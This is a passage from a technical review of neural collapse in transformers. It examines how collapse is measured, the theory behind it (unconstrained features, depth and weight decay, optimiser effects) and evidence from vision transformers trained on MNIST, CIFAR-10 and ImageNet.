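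Another common measure of similarity among an image's tokens is their average pairwise cosine, usually computed without first subtracting a mean. A component that all the tokens share can dominate this average. For example, if the tokens are perpendicular unit vectors, adding the same vector of length 10, perpendicular to all of them, to each token raises the cosine between any two from 0 to 0.99 without changing the distances between them.

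In language models the tokens of a sequence mostly have different labels, so Zhang and Papyan split the spread into only two parts there, between-class and within-class. Abrahao sorts the vocabulary into categories and uses a different set of three parts: the spread of vectors that share a next token, the spread of those tokens' means within a category, and the spread between categories. This split weights each token by its frequency, so common tokens dominate the shares. Wu and Papyan instead average over pairs of classes, which gives rare tokens as much weight as common ones.

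### Why the average cosine is no evidence of a simplex

Several studies have looked for a simplex by subtracting the overall mean from the class means and checking whether the average cosine between pairs is close to -1/(C-1). Abrahao proves that this check succeeds for any arrangement of equally long vectors. The proof reuses a step from the argument that the simplex is optimal: for C vectors of length one, the squared length of their sum is

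C + C(C-1) × (average cosine).

Centred class means add up to zero, so if they all have the same length, the average cosine between pairs of different means is exactly -1/(C-1). This result requires no other property of the network.

Four vectors can have the same average cosine as a four-class simplex without forming one. For example, the vectors (±0.949, ±0.316), with all four combinations of signs, each have length one and sum to zero, but they form a flat rectangle. Two pairs have a cosine of 0.8, two have -0.8 and two have -1, so the average is exactly -1/3, as in a simplex. Yet in each pair with a cosine of 0.8, the two classes are only 37 degrees apart. The deviation of cosines, which is the average distance of the cosines from -1/3, does distinguish the rectangle from a simplex. The six distances are 1.13, 1.13, 0.47, 0.47, 0.67 and 0.67, which average to 0.76, compared with zero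 for a simplex.

The earlier version of Abrahao's work made this mistake too. It grouped tokens into ten categories, found an average cosine of about -0.10 between category means, and treated this as a sign of a simplex because it was close to the ideal -0.111. Random groupings of the same tokens come as close to the ideal or closer. The average cosine departs somewhat from -1/(C-1) when the category means have unequal lengths or the centre is a weighted mean, but the departure reflects those inequalities, not how evenly the angles are spaced.

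The identity also undermines Wu and Papyan's measure of equal angles, which divides the standard deviation of the cosines by their mean. For their 29,233 classes, an exact simplex has a mean cosine of about -0.00003, so the measure divides by nearly zero when the geometry is close to a simplex. They found that as models grew, the mean cosine fell towards a plateau of roughly 0.001 while the ratio rose. They suggest that similarity had become concentrated in certain pairs of classes, but the falling mean could also produce this rise.

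### What the deviation of cosines can miss

The centering identity does not determine the deviation of cosines, and this measurement works well for ten classes. It is less informative for a thousand classes, because the nearly perpendicular random directions described earlier already have a deviation of only about 0.025 in 1,024 dimensions.

A thousand classes could also merge into 500 pairs, with the resulting 500 points forming a perfect simplex. No classifier could then exceed 50% accuracy. But the average deviation would be 0.002, lower than for random directions, because only 500 of the 499,500 pairs of classes coincide. Reporting the largest cosine or the smallest distance between any two class means would reveal the problem.

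Abrahao recommends measuring how much the cosines vary and comparing the result with data with no learned structure. The choice of comparison data affects how much structure the tokens appear to have. When a clustering algorithm sorts tokens into categories, the spread within categories is far smaller than in shuffled categories of the same sizes, by a factor of 20 to 31 on one set of tokens. Random points drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as those tokens gave factors of 12 to 25, so most of the apparent structure came from clustering an elongated cloud of points.

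### Weights and the nearest-mean rule

If W and M are each written out as one long vector, the squared NC3 distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine between them, so it is 0 for perfect alignment and 2 for no alignment. Papyan and colleagues defined the measure without the square, so 0.5 in their units corresponds to 0.25 in Zhang and Papyan's.

Adding the same vector to every class's weights can make NC3 large without changing the predicted probabilities, because it shifts all the scores for an input by the same amount. If the weights match the class means exactly except for a shared part as large as the rest, the squared distance is 0.59. Centring the weights before comparing them with the class means would remove this contribution.

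Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, track the part that all the weight vectors share with NC0, the length of their sum. Centred class means sum to zero, so weights that match them must too. NC0 must therefore vanish if NC2 and NC3 hold, but it can also vanish without collapse, so it can only rule collapse out. In their experiments on small convolutional networks, the run with the lowest NC3 under AdamW, an optimiser widely used for transformers, had an NC1 of 0.01 and an NC2 of 0.14, as low as under any other optimiser in that comparison. Its NC3 was 0.49, against 0.10 to 0.17 for the others, and its NC0 had grown since the start of training. Measuring only NC1 and NC2 would have made this network look fully collapsed.

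Wu and Papyan measure alignment (NC3) as the cosine between each class's weight vector and its class mean, with a target of 1. They also measure "uniform duality", which is how much this cosine varies between classes. The variation is zero whenever all the cosines are equal, even if every weight vector is at 60 degrees to its class mean, so uniform duality cannot replace NC3 as evidence of alignment.

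NC4 is the least demanding of the four. Zhao and colleagues found it satisfied whenever training accuracy approached 100%, whether or not the other three held, and left it out of their main analysis. Papers also score NC4 differently. Zhang and Papyan report disagreement, which falls to zero, while Wu and Papyan, like Zhao and colleagues, report agreement, which rises to one.

### What the simplex projection plot can show

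Zhang and Papyan also draw tokens as coloured points around a triangle, and a collapsed network produces three tight clusters at the corners. The plot depends on a sequence of choices:

1. Pick three classes at random and take their weight vectors from the last layer, each scaled to length one.
2. Replace these vectors with the closest set of three perpendicular vectors of length one. The algorithm does this by computing a singular value decomposition, USVᵀ, and dropping S, the part that records how unequal the angles were.
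3. Take the inner product of every token with each of the three perpendicular vectors, which gives it three coordinates.
4. Subtract the average of the three coordinates and draw the result in a plane, in such a way that the three perpendicular directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle.

Step 2 makes the directions perpendicular before step 4 draws them, so the corners are equally spaced for any three weight vectors. The triangle therefore results from the method and is not a finding. A cluster near a corner is evidence that the tokens of a class point towards that class's direction in the classifier and away from the other two, and that they have low spread in that plane.

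Steps 2 to 4 together are an ordinary perpendicular projection of the tokens onto one plane. In a model with 768 numbers per token, the plot therefore omits the other 766 dimensions. For example, the projections of three class means could have length one and stand exactly 120 degrees apart, while outside the plane the first two means extend 2 units in the same direction and the third extends 2 units the opposite way. The plot would show an equilateral triangle, but the true angles would be 46 degrees between the first two means and 154 degrees between each of them and the third.

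Spread also shrinks in the plot. The noise that put a typical example 8.3 units from its class mean in the earlier calculation moves it only about 0.42 units here. This is partly an advantage when judging a linear classifier, since much of the hidden spread is harmless. But clusters can look tight in the plot even when the trace ratio is large.

Full collapse always produces an even triangle when three classes are plotted, so a clearly uneven triangle or overlapping clouds are evidence against it. An even triangle does not establish collapse, and each plot covers only one of the 120 possible sets of three classes in CIFAR-10, or one of about 166 million in ImageNet. Measuring the deviation of cosines across all class means directly tests whether the angles are equal.

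### Comparing values between papers

Several formulas are called "NC2". One that Zhao and colleagues list takes the table of inner products between class means, scales it to length one, subtracts the corresponding table for a simplex, and divides the length of the difference by C². For the four vectors in the flat rectangle above, this formula gives 0.053, the same formula without the division by C² gives 0.85, and the deviation of cosines is 0.76.

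Two such tables of length one can differ by at most √2, so with ten classes the formula cannot exceed 0.014 after the division. But the NC2 values that Zhao and colleagues report for ten-class datasets run from 0.14 to 1.15, which would fit the formula only without the division. Other versions apply the formula to the weights, or to the products of weights and class means. The product version can be zero even when neither the weights nor the means form a simplex, as in Beggas's example, which stretches one and shrinks the other.

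Wu and Papyan measure how equal the class means are in length by dividing the standard deviation of the log lengths by the average log length. This score also depends on scale. Two class means of lengths 2 and 4 score 0.33, while lengths 20 and 40 score 0.10, although one is still twice as long as the other. Since class means grew longer in their larger models, a falling score does not by itself show that the lengths became more equal. Their measure of hyperspherical uniformity avoids this problem because it first scales every class mean to length one.

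There is also no agreed threshold for calling a network collapsed. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the smallest NC2 and NC3 values were around 0.1, while NC1 could be ten times smaller, so they judge each measure against its value before training and the lowest value reached in any run. This lets them compare degrees of collapse within one set of experiments, but it doesn't make raw values comparable between papers.

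### Training data and test data

Neural collapse is a claim about training examples. When Papyan and colleagues applied the nearest-mean rule to test images, they still used the class means of the training images. Wu and Papyan likewise computed class means from training text and measured NC4 on validation text.

On test data, NC1 cannot reach zero unless the network makes no errors. Suppose the training means form a perfect ten-class simplex and the network picks the nearest one. A misclassified test image must then be at least half as far from its own class mean as two class means are from each other. Zhang and Papyan's standard vision transformer has 95.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so its errors alone would make the trace ratio at least 0.026 when the spread is measured around the training means. The same network's ratio on training images could still be zero.

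Measured collapse also depends on the number of examples. A class mean estimated from a small sample is off by a random amount, which makes the class means look more spread out than they are. In the first case of the noise table, estimating each mean from 50 examples would cut the trace ratio from 69 to about 30 with no change in the network. Test sets are usually smaller than training sets, so this error can make a network look more collapsed on test data than it is.

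## Why would training push a transformer towards a simplex?

Cross-entropy training favours high scores for the right class, while a penalty on large parameters discourages them. If a network could place its last-layer representations anywhere, a simplex would be the best compromise between the two. Some very deep transformers have nearly the same optimum, but the proof does not cover the standard transformer block with a fixed penalty. AdamW, the usual optimiser for transformers, also applies the penalty in a way that can keep the last layer's weights from lining up with the class means.

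### A model with free representations

The unconstrained features model drops everything before the last layer. Each training example gets its own vector h, and training adjusts these vectors directly, together with the last layer's weights and offsets. With C classes and n examples in each, Zhu and colleagues minimise

(1/(Cn)) · Σ CE(Wh + b) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

The sum runs over all examples, and H is the matrix of all their vectors. CE is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the right class. The other terms penalise large W and H, which could otherwise grow without limit while the loss kept falling.

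Differentiating the loss shows what moves a representation. If p_j is the probability that the classifier gives to class j, a gradient step moves an example of class k in the direction

(1 − p_k) w_k − Σ p_j w_j, summed over the wrong classes j,

while the penalty draws it back towards zero. The weight vector of its own class pulls the example closer, and the other weight vectors push it away. If the right class has probability 0.5 and two wrong classes have 0.3 and 0.2, the direction is 0.5w₁ − 0.3w₂ − 0.2w₃, so the likelier mistake pushes harder. The weights follow the same rule with the roles swapped. Each weight vector moves towards the examples of its class and away from examples that wrongly give its class a high probability.

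In this model, NC1 is easy to derive. For fixed weights, the loss plus the penalty is a bowl-shaped function of each example's vector h, with exactly one lowest point. That function depends on the example only through its label, so all examples of a class have the same best h.

The loss favors even spacing because, for a given gap between the right score and the average wrong score, it is lowest when all the wrong scores are equal. Unequal gaps across examples also raise the average loss. Zhu and colleagues prove that with balanced classes and at least C numbers per representation, every global optimum is a simplex. All examples of a class have the same representation h, the weight vectors form the simplex, and each h equals its class's weight vector times √(λ_W/(nλ_H)).

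At the optimum, the pull and the penalty cancel, which gives every wrong class a probability of √(nλ_Wλ_H). With 5,000 examples per class, λ_W = 0.0005 and λ_H = 0.00001, this probability is 0.5%. The model needs some penalty to produce a simplex, but stronger penalties raise the probability. Once the formula reaches 1/C, the best solution is to shrink all weights and representations to zero, which leaves no simplex.

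Zhu and colleagues also prove that when each representation has more than C dimensions, every local minimum of the model's loss is a global one. Any other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle point, from which some direction lowers the loss. Gradient descent from a random start therefore almost surely ends at a simplex. Zhu and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with three optimisers, and report that all three reached collapse.

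### What the model ignores

*Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2025) criticises the model as "data-agnostic" because it gives the same result for any set of images. Two nearly identical images with different labels are as easy to separate as any others, since the model treats their representations as free vectors. A real network may need large weights to separate them, and the penalty on those weights could give a different arrangement a lower total loss than a simplex. Training also adjusts weights that all examples share, so moving one representation usually moves others.

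Zhu and colleagues reply that large networks can approximate almost any function, and that a penalty on all the weights indirectly limits the size of the representations. They also found that collapse persisted when they gave the training images random labels, so that the images of a class had nothing in common. This shows that their network was flexible enough to cluster arbitrary groups of images, but not that the simplex minimized the training objective.

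Jacot and colleagues drop the assumption of free vectors and prove that gradient descent with weight decay produces collapse in certain wide networks. Their proof applies only to networks that end in at least two linear layers in a row, and the transformers described so far end in just one.

### From free vectors to a deep transformer

Súkeník and colleagues analyse a whole transformer together with its training data. Their network adds position information to the tokens and passes them through L blocks, a final normalisation and a linear classifier. Each block has one attention head, masked as in a language model, and a feed-forward step, with residual connections around both. In the simplest version, the feed-forward step is a single linear layer followed by ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The main proof covers transformers that normalise after each step, and an appendix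 extends it to those that normalise before.

In this theory, a sample is a labelled token position together with the context before it. For images, the prediction comes from the last patch, so each image gives one sample.

The last normalisation gives every final vector of d numbers the length √d, so the matching simplified model needs no penalty on H. Solving it means choosing the weights and vectors that minimise the loss, where every vector has that length and identical contexts have identical vectors. If identical contexts always share a label, the optima under cross-entropy are exactly collapsed. With squared error and no offset in the last layer, the best weight vectors are perpendicular, and the class means still form a simplex once centred.

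The proof connects the transformer to this model in four steps:

1. The transformer's training objective equals the simplified objective for its last layer, plus the penalty on all earlier weights. It can therefore never fall below the simplified model's optimum.
2. One can construct ever deeper transformers whose final vectors approach the simplex while the penalty on their earlier weights approaches zero.
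3. The best transformer of a given depth does at least as well as the constructed one, so its objective also approaches the simplified optimum.
4. Any last layer that comes close enough to the optimal value must also lie close to an optimal arrangement, which is a simplex.

Step 2 depends on residual connections. Suppose a network has to multiply a number by e (about 2.718), and each layer multiplies it by 1 + x at a penalty of x². With one layer, x must be 1.718, and the penalty is 2.95. With ten layers, x is only 0.105 in each, and the total penalty is 0.11. With a hundred layers, the total is 0.01. Splitting a movement into many small steps therefore brings the total penalty close to zero.

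The constructed transformer moves one training example at a time along a smooth path, while ReLU keeps the others still. Further layers then move each class closer to its corner. A vanishing penalty forces the query and key weights towards zero, so every position attends equally to all earlier ones. In the text version, the first block therefore scales the token at each position by a different power of two, so that different contexts give different averages, and then averages the context. All later attention layers do nothing. Real transformers surely work differently, and the optimal one may too, but the construction only has to show that a sufficiently low objective is possible.

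Súkeník and colleagues estimate that the distance between the optimum and exact collapse shrinks with the network's depth L at least as fast as 1/√L, apart from logarithmic factors. Making the network four times as deep would then halve the distance.

### Why standard blocks may stop short

The feed-forward step of a standard transformer has two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them. In the multiplication example, each transformer layer would then multiply the number by 1 + x², using two weights of size x whose squares sum to 2x². The sum over all layers is 3.44 with one layer and about 2.01 with a hundred, and adding more layers can't bring it below 2.

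If the representations are a small distance ε from collapse, closing the gap lowers the loss by an amount proportional to ε², but the weights needed to close it increase the weight penalty by an amount proportional to ε. For small enough ε, the increase is larger than the reduction, so the best network does not quite reach the simplex. Súkeník and colleagues therefore prove collapse for these blocks only if the penalty on the earlier layers falls faster than 1/log L as depth L grows, while the penalty on the last layer stays fixed. They argue, less formally, that collapse generally fails if the penalty stays constant or shrinks equally in all layers.

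Practitioners usually apply the same fixed penalty to most of a transformer's weights, so for ordinary models this theory predicts partial collapse at best. The other assumptions matter too:

| Assumption | In practice |
|---|---|
| All classes have the same number of samples | True of CIFAR-10, false for next-token prediction |
| Identical contexts always have the same label | Usually true for images and whole documents, false for next-token prediction |
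| The objective includes a squared penalty on the weights (offsets and embeddings are exempt) | AdamW applies its penalty differently |
| Each token has at least 2V + 2 numbers, for a vocabulary of V | False for ordinary language models, but Súkeník and colleagues note that a bound independent of V is possible |
| Feed-forward steps have one linear layer and a constant penalty, or two layers and a vanishing penalty | Standard blocks have two layers, usually with a constant penalty |

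When one context has several possible labels, the best deep transformer still approaches the optimum of the simplified model, but that optimum generally isn't collapsed.

### Experiments with depth

Súkeník and colleagues trained networks with 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34 blocks to see whether the effect appears at realistic depths. Each representation had 64 numbers. They trained every network for 5,000 epochs on cross-entropy loss and averaged the results over five random seeds. The penalty was 0.005 for networks with one linear layer per block and 0.005/L for those with two. The transformers classified MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and IMDB film reviews.

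NC1, NC2 and NC3 all improved with depth in the transformers, as they did in residual networks without attention. In the deeper networks, the values roughly followed a power of the depth, most clearly in the networks without attention. If the 1/√L estimate held exactly over the whole range, going from 2 to 34 blocks would cut the distance from collapse by a factor of about 4 and NC1, a ratio of squared distances, by about 17.

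Every transformer in these experiments had only one linear layer in its feed-forward step, so the results don't cover the two-layer case, which matters most in practice. Súkeník and colleagues tested two-layer blocks only in residual networks on MNIST. With a constant penalty of 0.0025, the collapse measures barely changed with depth, as the theory predicts. With a penalty of 0.005/L, they improved with depth, but the penalty also fell as the depth L grew, and that alone may explain the improvement.

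The film reviews are also an easy test of the simplex, because they have only two classes, positive and negative. The centred means of two equally large classes are always equal in length and opposite in direction, so NC2 measured on class means would be zero in any such classifier. Súkeník and colleagues measure it on the weights instead. Some language runs were unstable, and the averages include only runs that had converged by the end of training.

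### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes the best possible transformer, which training may never find. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee against spurious local minima applies to free vectors, not to a transformer's weights. Garrod and Keating (2025), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, suggest another reason why training might end in collapse. They study models with several more layers after the free vectors. Earlier work had shown that collapse is not always optimal in such models when they have no residual connections. Garrod and Keating find that collapsed solutions are still more common in the loss landscape than other kinds of critical point, and argue that this is why researchers see collapse so often.

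The theorem also doesn't usefully estimate how deep a network must be. The construction uses a separate group of layers for each training example, and the bound on its total penalty grows with the number of examples. With the experiments' settings and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the bound falls below 1 only with more than 400 million layers per image. For comparison, guessing at random among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. Súkeník and colleagues expect that a network moving all examples at once would do better, and the trend in the experiments, which used 34 blocks or fewer, suggests that it does. The evidence for collapse at practical depths therefore comes from the experiments rather than the proof.

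Finally, the theorem does not cover tokens that the classifier never receives. Their final vectors do not affect the loss, and moving them separately would require larger weights. Training therefore pushes the classifier's input towards a simplex directly and the other tokens only indirectly.

### Optimisers and weight decay

Zhu and colleagues concluded from their three optimisers that collapse does not depend on the training algorithm. Zhao and colleagues found that it does, because optimisers differ in how they apply weight decay. Coupled decay adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, so the optimiser processes the penalty's gradient with the rest. Decoupled decay shrinks all weights by a small percentage at each step, separately from the gradient update. The two are equivalent in plain gradient descent but not in Adam, which divides each entry of the gradient by its typical recent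 size. Adam normally uses coupled decay, and AdamW uses decoupled decay.

Coupling affects the sum of the last layer's weight vectors, which must be zero for the weights to match the centred class means. The cross-entropy gradients for these vectors add up to zero over the classes, so under stochastic gradient descent (SGD) the loss cannot change the sum, and weight decay shrinks it exponentially. Zhao and colleagues prove this for any network with a linear last layer, including transformers.

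Adam's rescaling stops the updates from cancelling across classes. Zhao and colleagues study an extreme version that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose there are ten classes and, for one entry, the right class has a large negative gradient and the other nine have small positive ones. The values cancel, but the signs add up to eight, so every step adds the same vector to all the weights. Coupled decay can correct this, because as the weights grow, the penalty eventually flips some of the signs. Decoupled decay only limits the shared part, which settles at a positive size.

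Zhao and colleagues prove this for representations fixed at a simplex, with only the weights free to change. For ten classes, their equations give a final cosine of 0.6 between weights and class means, which is a squared NC3 distance of 0.8. Subtracting the part that the weights share leaves an exact simplex, perfectly aligned with the means, so the NC3 failure in this example is harmless. Centring the weights of real networks trained with AdamW would show how much of their NC3 distance has the same cause.

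Zhao and colleagues trained two small convolutional networks, ResNet9 and VGG9, for their main experiments, using MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They ran 3,888 combinations of network, data and settings for 200 epochs each, and analysed about 2,500 runs with at least 99% training accuracy. The table gives final values for ResNet9 on FashionMNIST in one set of runs. Signum is an optimiser that uses only the signs of averaged gradients.

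| Optimiser | Decay | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Coupled | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGD | Decoupled | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam | Coupled | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | Decoupled | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Signum | Coupled | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Signum | Decoupled | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.40 |

With better settings, decoupled SGD does as well as coupled SGD, judging by the run with the lowest NC3 for each. Momentum, which averages gradients over many steps, also accumulates a coupled penalty, so the same nominal decay acts up to ten times as strongly at a typical momentum of 0.9. AdamW's best run left the weights poorly aligned with the class means, even with a decay setting of 5, a hundred times Adam's. Zhao and colleagues report that AdamW also fell short of full collapse in a larger network, ResNet50, on ImageNet.

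Some weight decay seems necessary in practice. Without it, SGD reached perfect training accuracy within 40 epochs, but after 2,000 epochs NC1 was still about 0.2 and NC3 about 0.7. The best run with decay reached about 0.02 and 0.13 in 200 epochs. Too much coupled decay stops the network from learning, much as the free-vector model predicts. Even with moderate decay, collapse can stall. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, a network trained with Adam and cross-entropy classified every training image correctly from epoch 10, but its NC1 stayed above 0.076 for all 600 epochs. Switching to squared error made collapse attainable.

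These results are compatible with those of Zhu and colleagues, who included the penalty in the loss and so used coupled decay. The results also limit what the transformer theorem can predict about models trained with AdamW, because the theorem concerns the optimum of a loss with a squared penalty, and AdamW does not generally converge to that optimum.

Zhao and colleagues also trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with six layers and 512 numbers per token, and concluded that their findings largely carry over. The evidence is weaker than for convolutional networks. With SGD, stronger weight decay generally lowered the collapse measures. But with both Adam and AdamW, NC3 fell and then rose as decay increased, so the difference between coupled and decoupled decay was less clear. The comparison also includes every run with at least 50% training accuracy, so it can include networks that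 mislabel half of their training images and are far from the phase of training in which collapse normally appears.

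## Do standard vision transformers form the simplex?

The vectors that a standard vision transformer passes to its classifier can come close to forming a simplex, but the clearest case is a small model trained on an easy dataset with a loss that favours collapse. On ImageNet, the published figures show moderate spread within classes and are not enough to determine how even the angles between classes are. Patch tokens are much farther from a simplex, because the tokens of a single image remain clearly different from one another.

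### A small transformer on MNIST

The small MNIST transformer from *Neural Collapse Dynamics* has six layers and was trained with AdamW, first on cross-entropy and later on squared error. The collapse measures use all the training images and the classifier's input, which is the class token after the last normalisation.

NC1, measured here as the trace ratio, first fell below 0.05 between epochs 400 and 420 and levelled off at 0.015 to 0.021. A typical training image was therefore 12 to 14% as far from its class mean as the class means were from the overall centre. NC2, measured here as the average deviation of cosines, was about 0.05. With ten classes, the angle between a typical pair of class means was therefore within about 3 degrees of the ideal 96.4 degrees. Test accuracy was 98.8%.

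The tight classes are better evidence of collapse than the even angles. Ten random directions in 128 dimensions, measured from their own centre, have an average deviation of about 0.07, so 0.05 is only a little better than chance. The transformer also didn't reach the paper's stricter threshold for collapse, an NC1 below 0.01, within 800 epochs. ResNet-20, a convolutional network, reached it on the same digits by epoch 110, but it was trained with SGD, so the optimiser may explain the difference just as well as the architecture does.

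The main claim of *Neural Collapse Dynamics* is that a network collapses when the average length of its representations reaches a characteristic value. The transformer's classifier inputs had nearly the same average length in all three runs, but the paper cautions that this doesn't independently support the claim, because the last normalisation largely fixes that length.

The normalisation can also affect NC1. Suppose two images of a "7" have vectors that point the same way but have lengths of 800 and 1,000, and the numbers in each vector average to zero. The normalisation makes the vectors identical, so the difference between them no longer counts towards the spread. The lower figure, measured after normalisation, is the right one for judging the classifier, which only receives normalised vectors, but it can't be compared fairly with figures from networks that lack this step.

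A bigger limitation is the switch to squared error. The same paper reports that a simple network without attention never reached an NC1 below 0.076 on cross-entropy alone, and it reports no cross-entropy-only run for the transformer. The MNIST result therefore shows that a transformer can nearly collapse, but not that it would do so with cross-entropy, the usual loss. Súkeník and colleagues did use cross-entropy throughout their depth experiments, though with simplified feed-forward steps and 5,000 epochs of training.

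Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on CIFAR-10 with standard losses for 200 epochs, which is closer to ordinary practice. The best model classified 83.67% of test images correctly, a modest result that they attribute to the lack of data augmentation. For these models, they report only NC3 and NC0 (the sum of the weight vectors). Neither measures how tightly each class clusters or how evenly the class means spread, so these runs leave open whether standard vision transformers form the simplex on natural images.

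### What mixup does to the simplex

Many vision transformers are trained on blended images. In mixup, the network receives a weighted average of two training images and has to predict the same weighted average of their labels, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". The training inputs therefore can't all be represented by one point per class.

In *Pushing Boundaries*, Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024) examined what replaces it. They trained a vision transformer with 4-by-4-pixel patches, and a convolutional network for comparison, on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then projected the last-layer representations of blended images onto a plane for three random classes, much as in the triangle plots described earlier.

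Blends of two images from the same class gathered near that class's corner. Blends from different classes formed narrow channels along the boundaries between the corners, with the most even blends in the middle. During training, the classifier's weight vectors also became more equal in length and in the angles between them.

Fisher and colleagues explain the pattern with a version of the unconstrained features model. They assume that the weights already form a simplex and derive the best representation for each blend of two images. If both images belong to the same class, the label is that class whatever the proportions, so the best representation is exactly at that class's corner of the simplex. If they belong to different classes, the best representation combines the two weight vectors and shifts from one towards the other as the proportions change.

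NC1 therefore depends heavily on whether one measures it on blended or unblended images. Suppose a ten-class network puts unblended images exactly at the corners and each blend at the matching point on the line between two corners. (Fisher and colleagues saw roughly this arrangement when they trained the convolutional network with squared error.) NC1 is zero on the unblended images, but about 0.21 on blends of different classes in random proportions, if each blend is given the label of its larger part. A researcher who measured NC1 on the training inputs would conclude that the network had not collapsed.

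The evidence for the transformer itself is incomplete because the plots show only three classes at a time, in one plane, and the measurements across all classes cover the weights, not the class means. But mixup raised the transformers' test accuracy from 86.92% to 92.56% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.95% to 69.83% on CIFAR-100, so spread-out training representations are not in themselves a sign of poor training.

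### Pretrained models on ImageNet

*Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) compares three pretrained models that classify ImageNet's 1,000 classes and reports two sets of NC2 values for them. The last column shows the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the final class token.

| Model | Numbers per token | NC1 | NC2, main comparison | NC2, final-layer comparison | Accuracy from class token |
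|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (ViT-S) | 384 | 0.546 | 3.420 | 0.564 | 78.8% |
| Base (ViT-B) | 768 | 0.510 | 1.679 | 0.486 | 84.2% |
| Large (ViT-L) | 1,024 | 0.468 | 4.173 | 0.541 | 85.5% |

The large model has the tightest classes, but the base model has the best NC2 in both comparisons, so the model with the tightest classes need not have the most even angles. It is less certain that the large model has the worst angles, because it does in the main comparison but the small model does in the other.

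Accuracy from the class token rises with each increase in model size, so the study's description of these results as deeper models performing worse fits only the geometry.

The absolute values are hard to interpret because Krishna Kumar gives no formulas for the collapse measures and does not state which token or which images they use. If NC1 is the trace ratio, a value near 0.5 means a typical image lies about 70% as far from its class mean as the class means lie from the overall centre, at least five times the relative distance in the MNIST transformer. If the images come from the validation set, some of this spread is unavoidable because the models misclassify some of them. But by the argument used earlier for test data, error rates like those in the table would require an NC1 of only about 0.1.

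The main NC2 values, 3.42 for the small model and 4.17 for the large one, do not fit the usual formulas. With a thousand classes, the average deviation of cosines cannot exceed about 1, and the formulas that compare scaled matrices of inner products cannot exceed 2. The variation of norms can reach values this high, but only if fewer than a tenth of the classes have means far longer than the rest, which is unlikely after a normalisation step.

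The NC2 values in the final-layer comparison are smaller but just as hard to interpret. If NC2 is an average deviation of cosines, a value of 0.5 would put typical pairs of classes around 60 or 120 degrees apart, though even random directions in these spaces are within about 2 degrees of perpendicular. If it is a distance between scaled tables, the small model's 0.564 is impossible, because a thousand class means in 384 dimensions cannot score below 0.87. Until someone recomputes NC2 with a stated formula, these figures support at most a ranking of the three models.

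A shortage of dimensions does not explain the poor scores either. For the best arrangements of 1,000 classes in 384 and 768 dimensions, the root-mean-square deviation from the ideal cosine is only about 0.04 and 0.02, respectively. The large model has enough dimensions for an exact simplex but scores worse than the base model.

### The last layers and the class token

Class structure appears late in these models. In the base model, NC2 fell from 0.732 in the ninth of twelve layers to 0.464 in the eleventh, then rose slightly to 0.486 in the last. Accuracy from the class token rose from 60.4% to 81.3% to 84.2% across the same three layers. In the large model, accuracy was only 52.8% after 18 of 24 layers and rose by more than 30 points in the last six.

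The other tokens have largely stopped relying on the class token before these late gains appear. To measure this, Krishna Kumar averages the attention weights across a layer's heads and treats them as probabilities for a random walk. At each step, the walk moves from the current token to one it attends to, and tokens with heavier weights are more likely to be chosen. The class token's centrality is the share of time the walk spends on it in the long run. With 197 tokens, an equal share would be about 0.005.

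| Model | Centrality in the first layer | Centrality in the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.458 | 0.018 |
| Base | 0.502 | 0.004 |
| Large | 0.373 | 0.010 |

In the base model, the class token goes from receiving half of the walker's time to slightly less than an average token receives. The fall is not smooth in the large model, where centrality jumps from 0.004 to 0.049 in the 21st layer before dropping again.

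Krishna Kumar concludes that the best models bypass the class token and reach a consensus among the patches, but the measurements also fit a class token that collects information from the patches without passing it back. The walker moves from the token that receives information to the token that supplies it, so low centrality means that the patches receive little from the class token. It does not show how much the class token receives from the patches. In the base model, the class token's centrality had already fallen to 0.007 in the ninth layer, and the class token gained most of its remaining accuracy after that.

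The study also reports a rank correlation of 0.89 between centrality and NC2, and links the fall in centrality to better geometry. Both quantities tend to fall with depth, so they could correlate across layers even if neither affected the other. Krishna Kumar acknowledges that the results are correlational, because the study only examined models that were already trained.

### How far the patch tokens are from collapse

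In the same study, the average cosine between two last-layer patch tokens of the same validation image was 0.517 in the small model, 0.686 in the base model and 0.481 in the large one. If all tokens of a class had collapsed to one point, all three averages would be 1, so the patch tokens had not collapsed completely.

The cosines also set a lower bound on the trace ratio over all patch tokens. If every token is scaled to length one and c is the average cosine between the tokens of an image, the squared length of the image's mean token is about c and the within-sequence variance is about 1 − c. The between-class variance cannot exceed the average squared length of the image means, so the trace ratio is at least (1 − c)/c. This bound is about 0.9 for the small model, 0.45 for the base model and 1.1 for the large one.

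These are the lowest possible values, reached only if all images of a class have the same mean token and nothing is common to all classes. The true ratios must be higher. Zhang and Papyan measure a standard vision transformer as a baseline for their own design, but their measurements also cover all tokens and so mainly describe these patches.

Krishna Kumar's other similarity measure, which subtracts the image's mean token before computing the cosines, is less useful. It stays near -0.004 for long stretches of the early and middle layers in all three models. This plateau mostly reflects the centring identity described earlier, which gives -0.005 for any 196 centred patches of equal length, though Krishna Kumar interprets it as tokens remaining diverse. The later rise, to 0.111 in the large model, shows that the centred tokens have become unequal in length, not that they have become alike.

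### What the patches keep

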